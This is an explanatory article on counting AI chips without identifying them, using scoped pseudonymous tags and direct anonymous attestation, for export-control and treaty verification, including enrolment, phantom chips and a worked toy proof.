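# Counting distinct AI chips without identifying them: scoped pseudonyms and controlled linkability

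## What a count of AI chips must show, and how chips are counted today

AI chips are the specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies train and run large AI models. Governments are interested in them because they are physical, expensive and made by few firms, which makes them easier to track than software. Some rules now under discussion depend on a count of chips, such as how many a data centre runs with approved firmware or how many a country holds under a treaty. Controlled linkability is a family of cryptographic methods for obtaining such a count without identifying the individual chips.

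Suppose a regulator requests signed reports from the chips in a data centre and receives 10,000. They may come from 10,000 chips, or from one chip that sent 10,000 reports, since a digital report is easy to repeat. If every report includes the chip's serial number, the regulator can tell the two cases apart, but it also gets a lasting record of each chip. Removing everything that distinguishes one chip from another prevents such a record, but then the regulator cannot count the chips.

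Each of these reports is an attestation, a signed statement by a chip about what it is and what state it is in, for example that it is a genuine accelerator of a certain model running a certain firmware version. The digital signature is a number that the chip computes from the message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but cannot produce such a signature without the private key. The issuer, usually the chip maker, certifies that a key or secret belongs to a genuine chip. The verifier, here a regulator or a treaty inspectorate, checks the attestations and counts them. The operator, who owns the data centre, controls the host computer through which the chip communicates with the verifier. The operator can therefore block, delay or repeat messages, and often has a stake in the result. An attack in which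 one device poses as several is called a Sybil attack.

Controlled linkability replaces the serial number with a tag, a value that the chip computes afresh for each scope. A scope is an agreed piece of text, such as the name of a regulator followed by "December 2026", and it marks out the setting within which the verifier may link a chip's answers. The month in that text is the epoch, the length of one counting period. For the count to work, tags need these properties:

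- A chip that answers twice in one scope shows the same tag both times.
- Two different chips show different tags.
- Nobody without the chip's secret can tell whether tags from two different scopes belong to one chip.
- Nobody can produce a tag that the verifier will accept without a secret that the issuer has certified.

The verifier then counts each tag once to get the distinct count. In the example above, 10,000 attestations come from 10,000 chips if every tag is different, and from a single chip if they all carry the same tag.

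The usual way to show that a chip is genuine is to present its certificate, but the certificate identifies the chip. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The chip proves, roughly, that it holds the issuer's signature on some secret and that its tag is derived from that same secret and the given scope. The verifier learns neither the secret nor the signature.

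### Present practice: every chip gives its name

AI chips in use today are not designed to be counted without being identified. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, identifies itself individually. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), a design for collecting performance data from GPUs, notes that each H100 comes with a device identity certificate and a unique 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair.

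In a typical identity-based attestation of this kind, the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as new. The chip signs that number together with a description of its own state, and sends the signature along with its certificate. The verifier checks the issuer's signature on the certificate, then uses the chip's public key from the certificate to check the chip's signature on the message.

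The verifier then only has to count distinct public keys, because a chip that answers 10,000 times shows the same key every time. This defends against a Sybil attack about as well as any method in later sections, provided that the keys stay inside the chips.

The public key also works as a permanent serial number, so the verifier learns more than the count. If it stores each key with a date and a site, it can see when an operator moved or retired a machine and how quickly the operator is expanding. Two regulators that compare their files can match their entries for the same chip, and the chip maker can use its sales records to link each key to a customer. A domestic regulator may be entitled to all of this information. Rival states under a treaty have much more reason to object, since a list of keys and sites would show each side where the other's computing power is.

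Nvidia's fleet-management service, Fleet Intelligence, relies on identifying individual chips. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the service, to support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It is free to customers (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia says it will also keep checking shipments in person at customers' sites.

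According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool estimates location from server telemetry and from communications latency, the delay between a request and its reply. Latency puts an upper limit on distance because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so whatever sent it is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip look further away than it is, but cannot speed the reply up.

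Such a system records the identity of each GPU, so it can count distinct GPUs without any extra design. Scoped tags are worth considering only where someone wants the count and has a reason to do without the identities.

### The Chip Security Act is about location

The US Congress is close to writing chip tracking into law, and its purposes require identifying the chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips exported from the United States have mechanisms for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. By 4 December 2026, the leaders of both chambers had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, according to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*, a report in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose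 agreement was needed, had consented the day before. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

The draft leaves the method open, allowing facility inspections, company attestations or ping-based location signals (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). A company attestation here is a firm's own assurance, without a signature from a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track chips.

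*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require mechanisms for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The permitted mechanism closest to a count is a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's approved site. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a site could move anything it wanted to hide before the auditors arrived. The bill would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip.

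All of this concerns where chips are. It does not use anonymous counts, and could not, because a regulator that wants to know whether a particular chip has left Malaysia has to know which chip it is asking about. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, reaches the same conclusion about the system's design. It recommends that a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, be responsible for knowing and verifying each chip's intended location, even when the chip changes hands several times. That body could not follow a chip whose tag changes every month and cannot be matched to the previous month's.

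### What a distinct count proves

A count is more naturally used to verify a treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how states could check each other's compliance with limits on AI. In the low-technology version of their proposal, international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips, and install cameras so that declared chips do not leave unnoticed. In the high-technology version, chips attest to their own location remotely. In both versions, the inspectorate first locates the chips, through self-reports and inspections or by monitoring the plants that make them, and then keeps them under observation.

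Their proposal for limiting large training runs depends even more on the number of chips. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check the register, and the data centre then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Every chip missing from the register weakens that argument. In 30 days one chip supplies up to 720 chip-hours, so 5,000 undeclared chips supply up to 3.6 million. Scher and Thiergart use 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site, and several such sites could carry out a large run together by distributed training.

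Scoped tags, which Scher and Thiergart do not propose, could replace some repeat inspections by having the chips report every month. These reports may be good enough, depending on whether the treaty sets a maximum or a minimum number of chips.

Let N be the number of different valid tags that a verifier receives in one scope, and let M be the number of chips that actually exist under the operator's control. If each chip has exactly one secret and nobody can forge a tag, then every tag stands for a separate chip that answered, and so

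N ≤ M.

The count supports the statement "at least N compliant chips answered during this period", where "compliant" refers to the chip's state as attested at the moment of signing. With a monthly scope, a chip that answers on 1 December and burns out on 2 December is still in the December count, so the count does not show that N chips were all running on any one day.

The count is not an upper bound on the number of chips, because the operator controls the host computer and can leave a machine disconnected. Suppose a treaty caps a country at 100,000 chips and 90,000 tags arrive. The country may own 90,000 chips, or it may own 300,000 and have left 210,000 disconnected. The tags look the same in both cases. Better cryptography cannot fix this, because a proof about a chip that responded carries no information about a chip that did not.

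So the value of the count depends on what the operator would gain by cheating. An operator that benefits from looking large, such as one that must show it has converted at least 50,000 chips to approved firmware, will be tempted to make one chip answer as many. Tags prevent this, but they do nothing to stop an operator that benefits from looking small from holding chips back.

To check a cap, the verifier needs a separate total, T, from a source the operator does not control, most obviously production records. Scher and Thiergart consider the supply chain for AI chips narrow enough to monitor, and they prefer following chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. With a reliable T, the number of chips that did not answer is T − N. If the makers' records show 95,000 chips in the country and 90,000 tags arrive, then 5,000 chips are unaccounted for. They may be broken, in storage,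 switched off for maintenance, or doing forbidden work. If N equals T, every chip in the records has answered, and the lower and upper bounds on the number of chips are equal.

Two weaknesses remain. The total covers only chips that passed through the monitored supply chain, so T is too low if chips were smuggled or made in an undeclared factory. Anonymous tags also let the verifier learn that 5,000 chips are missing, but not which 5,000. With identity-based attestation, it could ask to see each missing chip by serial number, but with scoped tags it has to account for the shortfall in some other way, such as by sending inspectors to look at the machines that the operator says are broken. This limitation may be unacceptable for some treaties.

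### Why hashing the serial number does not work

There is a cheap way to make tags that occurs to most people who think about the problem, and it fails badly enough to be worth working through. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a fixed-length number which looks random. The function is easy to compute forwards, and nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards. Each chip hashes its serial number together with the month:

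tag = H(serial number, "December 2026").

This appears to be what the regulator wants. The chip keeps the same tag throughout December and gets one that looks unrelated in January. With 256-bit tags, the chance that any two of 10 million chips share a tag is below 1 in 10⁶³.

But nobody needs to run the function backwards. Password crackers use guess-and-check: they hash every candidate and see which result matches. Here the candidates are the serial numbers. Suppose that there are 10 million of them and that the regulator has the list. Assume also a speed of one million hashes per second, which is modest for one core of an ordinary processor. Then

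10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 per second = 10 seconds.

After ten seconds the regulator has a table that pairs every possible December tag with its serial number. At 40 bytes per entry, the table takes up 400 megabytes. The regulator can use it to look up the serial number behind any December tag, including tags that have yet to arrive. A table for January takes another ten seconds to compute, and tables for a whole year take two minutes. At a billion hashes per second, a reasonable assumption for a single graphics card, the December table takes a hundredth of a second.

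Keeping the list secret would not help much. The maker has it, operators have their own parts of it on their invoices, and the optional register in the committee's version of the Chip Security Act could easily end up containing much of it. An attacker also doesn't need the list. If serial numbers have twelve decimal digits, there are 10¹² possible numbers, and the same graphics card can try them all in about 17 minutes.

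A hash hides its input only when there are too many possible inputs to try. *Penrose* uses hashes to conceal which programs a GPU runs. It hashes sequences of eight kernels (small programs that run on a GPU) and estimates that about 10,000 kernels are publicly available, which makes 10³² possible sequences. The entire Bitcoin network, which computes about 10²¹ hashes per second, would need over 3,100 years to try them all. The same network could try ten million serial numbers in 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Even with 10³² possible sequences, an attacker can hash the most popular ones and look for matches, so *Penrose* proposes mixing in a secret value for each application.

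Each chip could hash its serial number with a deliberately slow function, like those used to protect stored passwords. But if each hash takes a tenth of a second, someone could still hash 10 million serial numbers in about twelve days on one core, or 17 minutes on a thousand cores. All chips could instead mix one shared secret value into the hash, but then anyone who extracts it from a single chip can reverse the tags of all the others. If the regulator holds the secret, the chips have no protection from the regulator.

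The scheme's second fault is that it doesn't prove the chips exist. Serial numbers are not secret, so an operator who knows 10,000 of them can compute 10,000 valid tags without having any chips. The verifier could require each chip to sign its tag with its identity key, but checking the signature requires the chip's public key, which would reveal the identity that the hash was meant to hide.

If each chip has its own long random secret, and that secret is hashed in place of the serial number, guess-and-check no longer works, because a secret of 256 random bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. But the verifier cannot tell whether a tag comes from a real chip's secret or from a number the operator made up, and the operator can make up as many as it likes. The verifier needs evidence that the issuer certified the secret behind the tag, without learning which certified secret it is. This evidence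 comes from the credential, which is the issuer's signature on the chip's secret, and from a zero-knowledge proof that the chip holds that credential.

### Anonymous GPUs without a count

*Penrose* also shows what happens when a system keeps GPUs anonymous and has no tags. The system is meant to tell chip designers how their products perform in real use. Each participating GPU gathers performance measurements into a histogram, encrypts it, and sends it to a server that can add encrypted histograms but cannot read them. The designers decrypt only the totals. Every histogram travels by a new route over Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, so the server cannot tell which GPU sent it or link it to that GPU's other submissions.

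That is good for privacy, but it also prevents the server from counting the GPUs taking part. McDougall and colleagues calculate that 100,000 GPUs would together send about 33 histograms per second. They also found that an ordinary Intel desktop processor takes 105 milliseconds to encrypt one histogram, which is between nine and ten per second. Four desktop computers could therefore match the traffic of 100,000 GPUs, and the two would look much the same to the server. This is not a flaw by the designers' own standards, because their threat model assumes that everyone follows the protocol, but a regulator cannot assume that of the companies it regulates.

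*Penrose* considers participants who send false data. An H100 could sign its measurements with its device-unique key, it notes, which would show that they come from a legitimate GPU but would also identify the device. It mentions anonymous attestation and Enhanced Privacy ID, an Intel scheme that lets a device prove it is genuine without revealing which device it is, as alternatives, but builds neither. Anonymous attestation alone would let the server reject desktop computers posing as GPUs, but it would not stop one genuine GPU from reporting as a thousand unless each report also carried a tag that repeats when the same GPU reports again.

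## Giving each chip exactly one secret

The rule that the distinct count N cannot exceed the number of chips M holds only if every tag stands for a separate chip. The cryptography behind tags guarantees something weaker, that every tag stands for a separate secret certified by the issuer. If an operator can use S certified secrets, then

N ≤ S.

Whether S is also at most M depends on how the issuer gives out credentials. Every guarantee in later sections therefore depends on enrolment, the procedure in which a chip obtains its one certified secret.

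*One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, states the bound formally for direct anonymous attestation (DAA), a scheme designed for the small security chips in ordinary computers. An attacker who controls n enrolled chips can produce at most n signatures in one scope that do not link to each other. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) uses the same fact to infer that two messages signed in one scope come from different signers if they do not link. Both papers treat each certified secret as a separate signer, so a chip with three certified secrets counts as three signers.

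Having fewer secrets than chips is also a problem. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) considers putting the same secret key into every device. Nobody could tell the devices apart, but once someone extracted and published the key, verifiers couldn't tell real devices from fake ones. Even without an attack, a count would fail because all the chips would show the same tag and N would be 1.

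### Enrolment step by step

A chip enrols once, preferably at the factory. When it enrols, it identifies itself with its factory key, the permanent key pair that the maker installs and certifies. It is anonymous only afterwards, when it answers verifiers.

The procedure below combines the factory-key check that Camenisch describes with the jointly chosen secret from *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026), a draft internet standard. It uses points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together or multiplied by a whole number. Multiplying a point B by a number x is easy, but the scheme relies on nobody being able to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to recover x from B and x·B.

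1. The chip picks two random numbers, a and s, and computes C = a·J + s·Q, where J and Q are fixed public points. C is a commitment: the chip can no longer change a, but C does not reveal it, because every possible a fits C with some value of s.
2. The chip sends C to the issuer, with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a and s.
3. The chip uses its factory key to show that C came from it. In Camenisch's version, the issuer encrypts a random number that only this factory key can decrypt, and the chip returns a hash of that number and the commitment. A chip whose factory key makes signatures, such as Nvidia's H100, could instead sign C together with a random number from the issuer.
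4. The issuer checks the maker's certificate for the factory key and looks the key up in its register. If the key has already enrolled, the issuer refuses.
5. The issuer picks its own random number r and computes C + r·J, which equals (a + r)·J + s·Q. This is a commitment to a + r, although the issuer does not know a.
6. The issuer signs the new commitment, enters the factory key and r in its register, and sends the signature and r to the chip.
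7. The chip computes x = a + r and checks the signature. The number x is the chip secret, and the signature is its credential.

For example, suppose numbers wrap around at 101, the chip picks a = 37, and the issuer picks r = 80. The sum is 117, which wraps around to x = 16. The issuer knows only r, and since a could be anything from 0 to 100, x could be too. Real systems use numbers of about 255 bits.

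A stolen credential is useless without the secret. Kalos and Bernstein (2026) point out in *Blind BBS Signatures* that a thief who copies an issuer's database of ordinary BBS signatures and the messages they cover can impersonate the holders. If the signature covers a committed secret that the issuer never saw, the database does not contain the secret the thief needs.

In Camenisch's version, the issuer is secure only if it enrols chips one at a time or in small batches of perhaps 20 to 30, finishing each batch before starting the next. At 25 chips per batch and two seconds per batch, enrolling 100,000 chips would take a little over two hours, which would hardly slow down a factory.

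### Why neither side chooses the secret alone

A tag depends only on the chip secret and the scope, so an issuer that chose the secrets itself could compute every chip's tag for every month and identify the chip behind each one, as a regulator can with hashed serial numbers. The chip's own part of the secret, a, prevents this.

In the original DAA protocol, the chip generates its entire secret. This protects it from the issuer but allows two chips to end up with the same secret. Someone who has stolen one chip's secret could enrol a second chip with it, and the two would count as one. An operator that wanted to understate its chip count could give many chips the same secret if it found a way to feed them numbers of its choice. A thousand chips would then all respond, but with the same tag.

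The issuer's part, r, makes the secrets different even if the chips' parts, a, are equal. Kalos and Bernstein include r to guard against the reuse of stolen secrets and stolen commitments, and they advise issuers to use a different r for each holder. Doing so also protects the count against faulty random number generators. If a fault left only 32,768 possible values of a, a million chips would show at most 32,768 tags without a different r for each chip, but a million tags with one. Their privacy would still be lost, because the issuer knows each r and could try all 32,768 values of a for each chip in its register.

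The chip must also commit to a before it learns r. Otherwise, it could choose a to produce any secret. For example, if r = 80, it could get the secret 16 by choosing a = 37.

Only the factory key and the register limit each chip to one credential. If the issuer didn't check the key against the register, one chip could run the procedure 10,000 times and collect 10,000 valid secrets. Camenisch leaves the limit to the issuer, which "might not want to grant too many credentials" to one device, but a regulator that wants to count chips has to set the limit at one per chip.

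The register matters even more in the version of DAA that Camenisch and colleagues propose, in which the host computer adds its own secret number to the chip's. This is meant to protect users' privacy if someone has tampered with the chip. In a data centre the operator controls the host, so the operator could produce a new combined secret at each enrolment by changing the host's number. The issuer must therefore refuse any factory key it has already enrolled, even if the combined secret looks new.

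### What counts as one chip

"One secret per chip" is ambiguous because AI hardware consists of nested units. A die is a single piece of silicon. A package is the sealed component that holds one or more dies, usually with their memory, and a board carries one or more packages. Software can also divide a GPU into partitions, each of which a program can use as if it were a smaller GPU.

Nvidia has counted the same kind of rack in two ways. Its GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 packages, each with two dies. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU* reports that in 2025 the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, apologised for changing how it counts and announced a successor called Vera Rubin NVL144. The 144 referred to dies, and the research firm SemiAnalysis noted that the rack would still have 72 packages. By 2026 the rack was called Vera Rubin NVL72, with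 two dies in each of its 72 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

The distinct count for one such rack depends on which unit has its own secret. The table assumes two packages per board and seven partitions per package, the maximum that Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature allows.

| Unit with its own secret | Distinct count for one rack |
|---|---|
| Board | 36 |
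| Package | 72 |
| Die | 144 |
| Partition | 504 |

A rule might require an operator to convert 50,000 chips to approved firmware, counting each package as one chip, while the issuer certifies a secret for every die. If each package holds two dies, the operator could pass by converting only 25,000 packages. Under a cap of 100,000 packages, the same mismatch would make an operator with exactly 100,000 appear to own 200,000.

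The package is usually the best choice. Makers sell and ship packages, so the count can be compared with sales records and customs forms, and nobody can divide a package into two working ones. Partitions are the worst choice because the operator can create and remove them in software, so they should have no secrets of their own. If all seven partitions of a GPU must use their package's secret, they show the same tag and together add one to the count.

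In some designs, several chips share one secret. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that checks and signs claims about their use. One enclosure may hold several AI chips but only one guarantee processor. If the guarantee processor holds the secret, an enclosure with eight chips produces one tag.

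The issuer can correct for this by signing the number of chips along with the secret, because a BBS credential can include other facts that its holder reveals when asked. The verifier adds up the numbers attached to the distinct tags. If 1,000 enclosures have credentials for eight chips each and 500 have credentials for four, the verifier receives 1,500 tags and counts 10,000 chips. The number is signed at enrolment, so the total is too high if some chips have since failed. An unusual number also makes an enclosure easier to recognise from one month to the next.

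### Repairs and firmware updates

A chip that loses its secret and enrols again can be counted twice. Suppose all 10,000 chips at a site answer on 1 December, a firmware update erases their secrets on 15 December, and they all enrol and answer again before the end of the month. The verifier has then received 20,000 valid tags in the December scope, although nobody has forged anything or broken a rule.

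Such losses could be routine. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install an update every three months or stop their chips from working. Some devices also derive their keys by mixing a permanent hardware secret with a hash of their firmware, so that corrupted firmware cannot use the keys of sound firmware. A chip that derived its part of the secret, a, this way would get a new a with every firmware update. The simplest precaution is to derive a from the permanent hardware secret alone, or to store it where updates do not reach.

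The issuer can also recognise a returning chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on an identity fused into the hardware. A firmware update does not change this identity, so the issuer can find the chip's earlier entry in its register and reissue the credential with the same r. Kalos and Bernstein allow this for holders who want to keep their pseudonym.

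Reusing r won't reproduce the secret if the chip has lost a. In the earlier example, a = 37 and r = 80 gave the secret 16. If the chip returns with a = 52, the same r gives 31, and its tags change. The issuer therefore needs to check that a is unchanged. In DAA, the chip shows a tag during enrolment for a scope named after the issuer, and the issuer stores it. If the returning chip shows the same tag, it has the same secret, and Camenisch says the issuer should then grant the credential again. With a jointly chosen secret, the chip could show a similar value computed from a alone.

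If a chip permanently loses its secret a, the issuer can give it a new one whose credential becomes valid only when the next epoch begins. The December count still includes the chip if it has already answered that month. Otherwise the count omits it and is somewhat too low, but still valid as a lower bound.

The enclosures that Petrie and colleagues describe are a harder case because they erase all their secrets when they detect tampering, and a sensor may raise a false alarm. If the factory key is among the erased secrets, the chip can no longer prove its identity. The maker would have to inspect it, install a new factory key and link that key to the chip's old entry in the register. Without that link, the issuer would treat the repaired chip as new.

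A replacement chip is different because it is another chip. If 100 of a site's 10,000 chips fail during December after answering, and their replacements also answer, the verifier receives 10,100 tags. All of them are correct, but M has to include every chip the operator had at any time during the month.

### Copied secrets

Physical attacks on server hardware have exposed attestation keys, so a verifier should expect some chip secrets to leak. A leak does limited damage to a count. An operator that extracts one chip's secret and credential can load them onto 1,000 ordinary computers, all of which will produce valid answers. But they will all show the same tag as the original chip, so the verifier will count them and the original as one chip.

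A leaked secret does more harm to attestation than to the count. A computer with a copy of a chip's secret can falsely report that it is a genuine accelerator with approved firmware. The operator can then take the real chip off the network and use it for forbidden work while that computer responds each month in its place. N is still no larger than the number of chips, but it is no longer a count of compliant chips.

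A leaked factory key is only slightly worse. A thief can use it to enrol in the chip's place and get one secret, but only if the chip has not already enrolled, because the issuer will refuse to enrol it again. Leaking the issuer's signing key would be far worse, because anyone who has it can certify any number of secrets.

When a chip's secret leaks publicly, verifiers can blacklist it. For each scope, they compute the tag that the secret would produce and reject any answer that shows that tag. Camenisch adds that nobody needs to certify the blacklist, since anyone can check that a published secret and its credential belong together. Blacklisting does not help against an operator that keeps a stolen secret to itself.

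The hardware therefore matters mainly because it limits how many secrets an operator can extract. Petrie and Aarne argue in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that an enclosure used for verification only has to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could open a large number of devices unnoticed. This seems a reasonable standard for a count, where ten false answers among 100,000 matter little but 10,000 matter a great deal.

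### Chips that do not exist

A dishonest issuer can add any number of false tags. It makes up a secret, signs it, and gives the secret and signature to a program posing as a chip on an ordinary server. If the issuer creates P such phantom chips, the bound becomes N ≤ M + P, and the verifier cannot tell which tags are false.

The cryptography does not stop a corrupt issuer from inventing new chips, and its designers do not claim that it does. Kalos and Bernstein assume an honest issuer when they discuss Sybil attacks. Under the definition of security that Camenisch and colleagues use, a corrupt issuer still cannot link an honest chip's tags across scopes or produce a signature that appears to come from an honest chip.

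The issuer will often be a chip maker under the authority of one of the states the count is meant to check. In the earlier example, 5,000 of a country's 95,000 recorded chips did not answer. Adding 5,000 phantoms would close that gap and let the country use 5,000 real chips as it pleases.

The issuer can publish its total number of enrolments, E, so that verifiers can check that N is no larger than E, but this achieves little on its own. In the example, the issuer truthfully publishes 95,000, the verifier receives 95,000 tags, and the check passes because phantoms have replaced real chips that sent no tags. The published total is more useful when a state wants to overstate its number of chips. If it has 40,000 chips and needs to show 50,000, the issuer has to publish a false total, which others can compare with outside evidence.

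Fabrication records can supply such evidence. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a supply chain made up of few companies, in which Nvidia designs most of the chips and TSMC fabricates them. Since the two companies are separate, TSMC's output can be checked against Nvidia's enrolments. More enrolments than packages would mean that some chips are phantoms, and fewer would mean that some real chips were never enrolled. Chips could go unenrolled if someone diverted parts before the guarantee processor was added, an attack that Petrie and Aarne consider.

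The comparison has a margin of error because the number of defective dies is uncertain. If a foundry made a million dies and the number that worked is uncertain by 2 per cent, 20,000 phantoms could go undetected. Counting finished packages would be more exact. Neither method helps if the same government controls the foundry and the issuer. Fabrication records also cannot reveal credentials that the issuer signed in secret and left out of its total.

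Joint issuance deals with those secret credentials. Several parties, such as a treaty's member states, each hold a share of the signing key, and a credential is valid only if enough of them help sign it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a quorum of states could similarly control the rules that their guarantee processors enforce. The other signers also need evidence that each chip exists. The maker could issue false factory certificates, so inspectors would need to watch packages go through enrolment at the plant.

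Of these remedies, only joint issuance combined with inspection at the plant would have stopped the 5,000 phantoms, but it is also the most expensive. If all the states have to sign, any one of them can hold up a rival's chips by refusing, and if two out of three are enough, two can conspire. Repairs also become awkward, because a chip that enrols again in the field reveals its factory key, and perhaps its owner, to every signer.

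The signers also depend on the maker's hardware to keep each secret inside its chip. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system for protecting data on its GPUs, outsiders cannot verify that system thoroughly because it is proprietary and complex and lacks public specifications. States that do not trust each other would probably want a more open design before relying on one for a treaty.

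## Direct anonymous attestation: one tag per chip and scope

Ordinary computers have been able to produce scoped tags since the 2000s. In 2004 Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation (DAA) for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on a computer's motherboard that stores keys and signs statements about the machine. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard, adopted the scheme. *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability* (Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, 2013) put the number of TPMs in computers at about 200 million.

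DAA replaced an arrangement that relied on a trusted third party, the "privacy certification authority". As Camenisch describes it, a TPM generated a new key pair when needed and used its factory key to prove to the authority that it was genuine. The authority certified the new key, and the TPM showed only that key to verifiers. Such an authority could make chips countable by certifying one key per chip per month. But it would have to be available for every certificate, and its records would show which chip held which key, so a verifier that obtained them could identify every chip. DAA needs the issuer only once, at enrolment.

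### How a chip answers

In one of the two versions of DAA that Camenisch and colleagues describe, a chip's credential consists of four points on an elliptic curve, C₁ to C₄. The issuer has two private numbers, u and v. With the chip's help, it produces the points without learning the chip secret x, so that

C₂ = v·C₁,  C₄ = x·C₂  and  C₃ = u·(C₁ + C₄).

Nobody knows a practical way to produce four such points for a new secret without u and v. The chip uses its secret and credential as follows:

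1. The verifier sends the scope, say "Inspectorate, December 2026", and a fresh random number, the challenge.
2. The chip hashes the scope to a point on the curve, B = H(scope). Every chip gets the same B.
3. The chip computes its tag, K = x·B.
4. It multiplies all four points of the credential by one new random number. The three equations still hold, but the points look unrelated to any it has shown before, so the verifier cannot recognise the credential.
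5. It proves in zero knowledge that the same x satisfies both K = x·B and C₄ = x·C₂. This ties the tag to the certified secret.
6. It includes the challenge, the scope and a description of its own state in the proof, which makes the proof a signature on them.

The verifier then does the following:

1. It computes B from the scope itself, and does not accept a B from the operator.
2. It checks that C₁ is not the zero point, and that C₂ = v·C₁ and C₃ = u·(C₁ + C₄). It does not know u and v, but it can test the equations against the issuer's public key with a pairing, an operation that combines two points into one value.
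3. It checks the proof and makes sure that the proof covers its challenge.
4. It looks K up in its list for this scope. If K is new, the verifier adds an entry. If K is already there, it only updates the chip's attested state. The distinct count N is the number of entries.

Without the check on C₁, an operator could ruin the count by making up secrets and producing as many valid tags as it liked, because the equations hold for every x when all four points are zero. One version of DAA became an international standard without this check, and anyone could forge attestations under it.

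The challenge keeps the attested state current. Without it, an operator could record a chip's answer on 1 December, install different firmware on 2 December, and replay the old answer on 20 December. Preventing double counting doesn't require the challenge, because a replayed answer has the same tag as the original, and a December answer is useless in January because B has changed.

TPMs are slow, so the host computer does most of the work that does not involve x, including step 4. A dishonest host can remove the machine's anonymity, for instance by adding a name to every message, but it cannot answer without the chip. This division of trust suits a data centre because the host belongs to the operator, whose privacy the tags protect.

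### A toy example

Small whole numbers can replace points on a curve in an example. Multiplying any two of the eleven numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18 and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23 (multiplication modulo 23) always gives one of the same eleven numbers. In this group, x·B means x copies of B multiplied together, usually written Bˣ.

Suppose the December scope hashes to 4 and the January scope to 9, and two chips have secrets 3 and 7. For the first chip in December, 4³ = 64 leaves a remainder of 18, so its tag is 18. The other three tags are computed the same way.

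| Chip secret | December tag (base 4) | January tag (base 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 16 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 |

If three answers arrive in December with the tags 18, 8 and 18, the verifier adds entries for 18 and 8. It already has an entry for the third tag, so N stays at 2.

The operator could try to get a third entry by inventing the secret 5, whose December tag is 4⁵ = 12. The zero-knowledge proof prevents this. Suppose the first chip's credential contains C₂ = 12 and C₄ = 12³ = 3. The chip randomises it by raising both numbers to the power 4, which gives C₂ = 13 and C₄ = 12. It now has to show that the secret linking 4 to its tag 18 also links 13 to 12:

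1. The chip picks a random number, k = 6, and computes T₁ = 4⁶ = 2 and T₂ = 13⁶ = 6.
2. It hashes T₁, T₂, the tag, the credential, the scope and the message to get a number c. Say c = 5.
3. It computes s = k + c·x = 6 + 5·3 = 21. Exponents in this group wrap around at 11, so s = 10.
4. The verifier checks that 4ˢ = T₁·18ᶜ, where both sides equal 6, and that 13ˢ = T₂·12ᶜ, where both sides equal 16.

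The chip only needs to send c and s, because the verifier can compute T₁ and T₂ from the two equations and check that they hash to c. *simTPM* (2019), which adapts the TPM to phone SIM cards, uses this method.

An operator that shows the tag for secret 5 with a credential for secret 3 needs one value of s that satisfies both equations. If it used k₁ for T₁ and k₂ for T₂, then s has to equal both k₁ + 5c and k₂ + 3c, which is possible for only one value of c. But c is a hash of T₁ and T₂, so the operator has to choose both before it knows c. Each attempt has a 1 in 11 chance of success in this group and roughly a 1 in 10⁷⁶ chance on a real curve.

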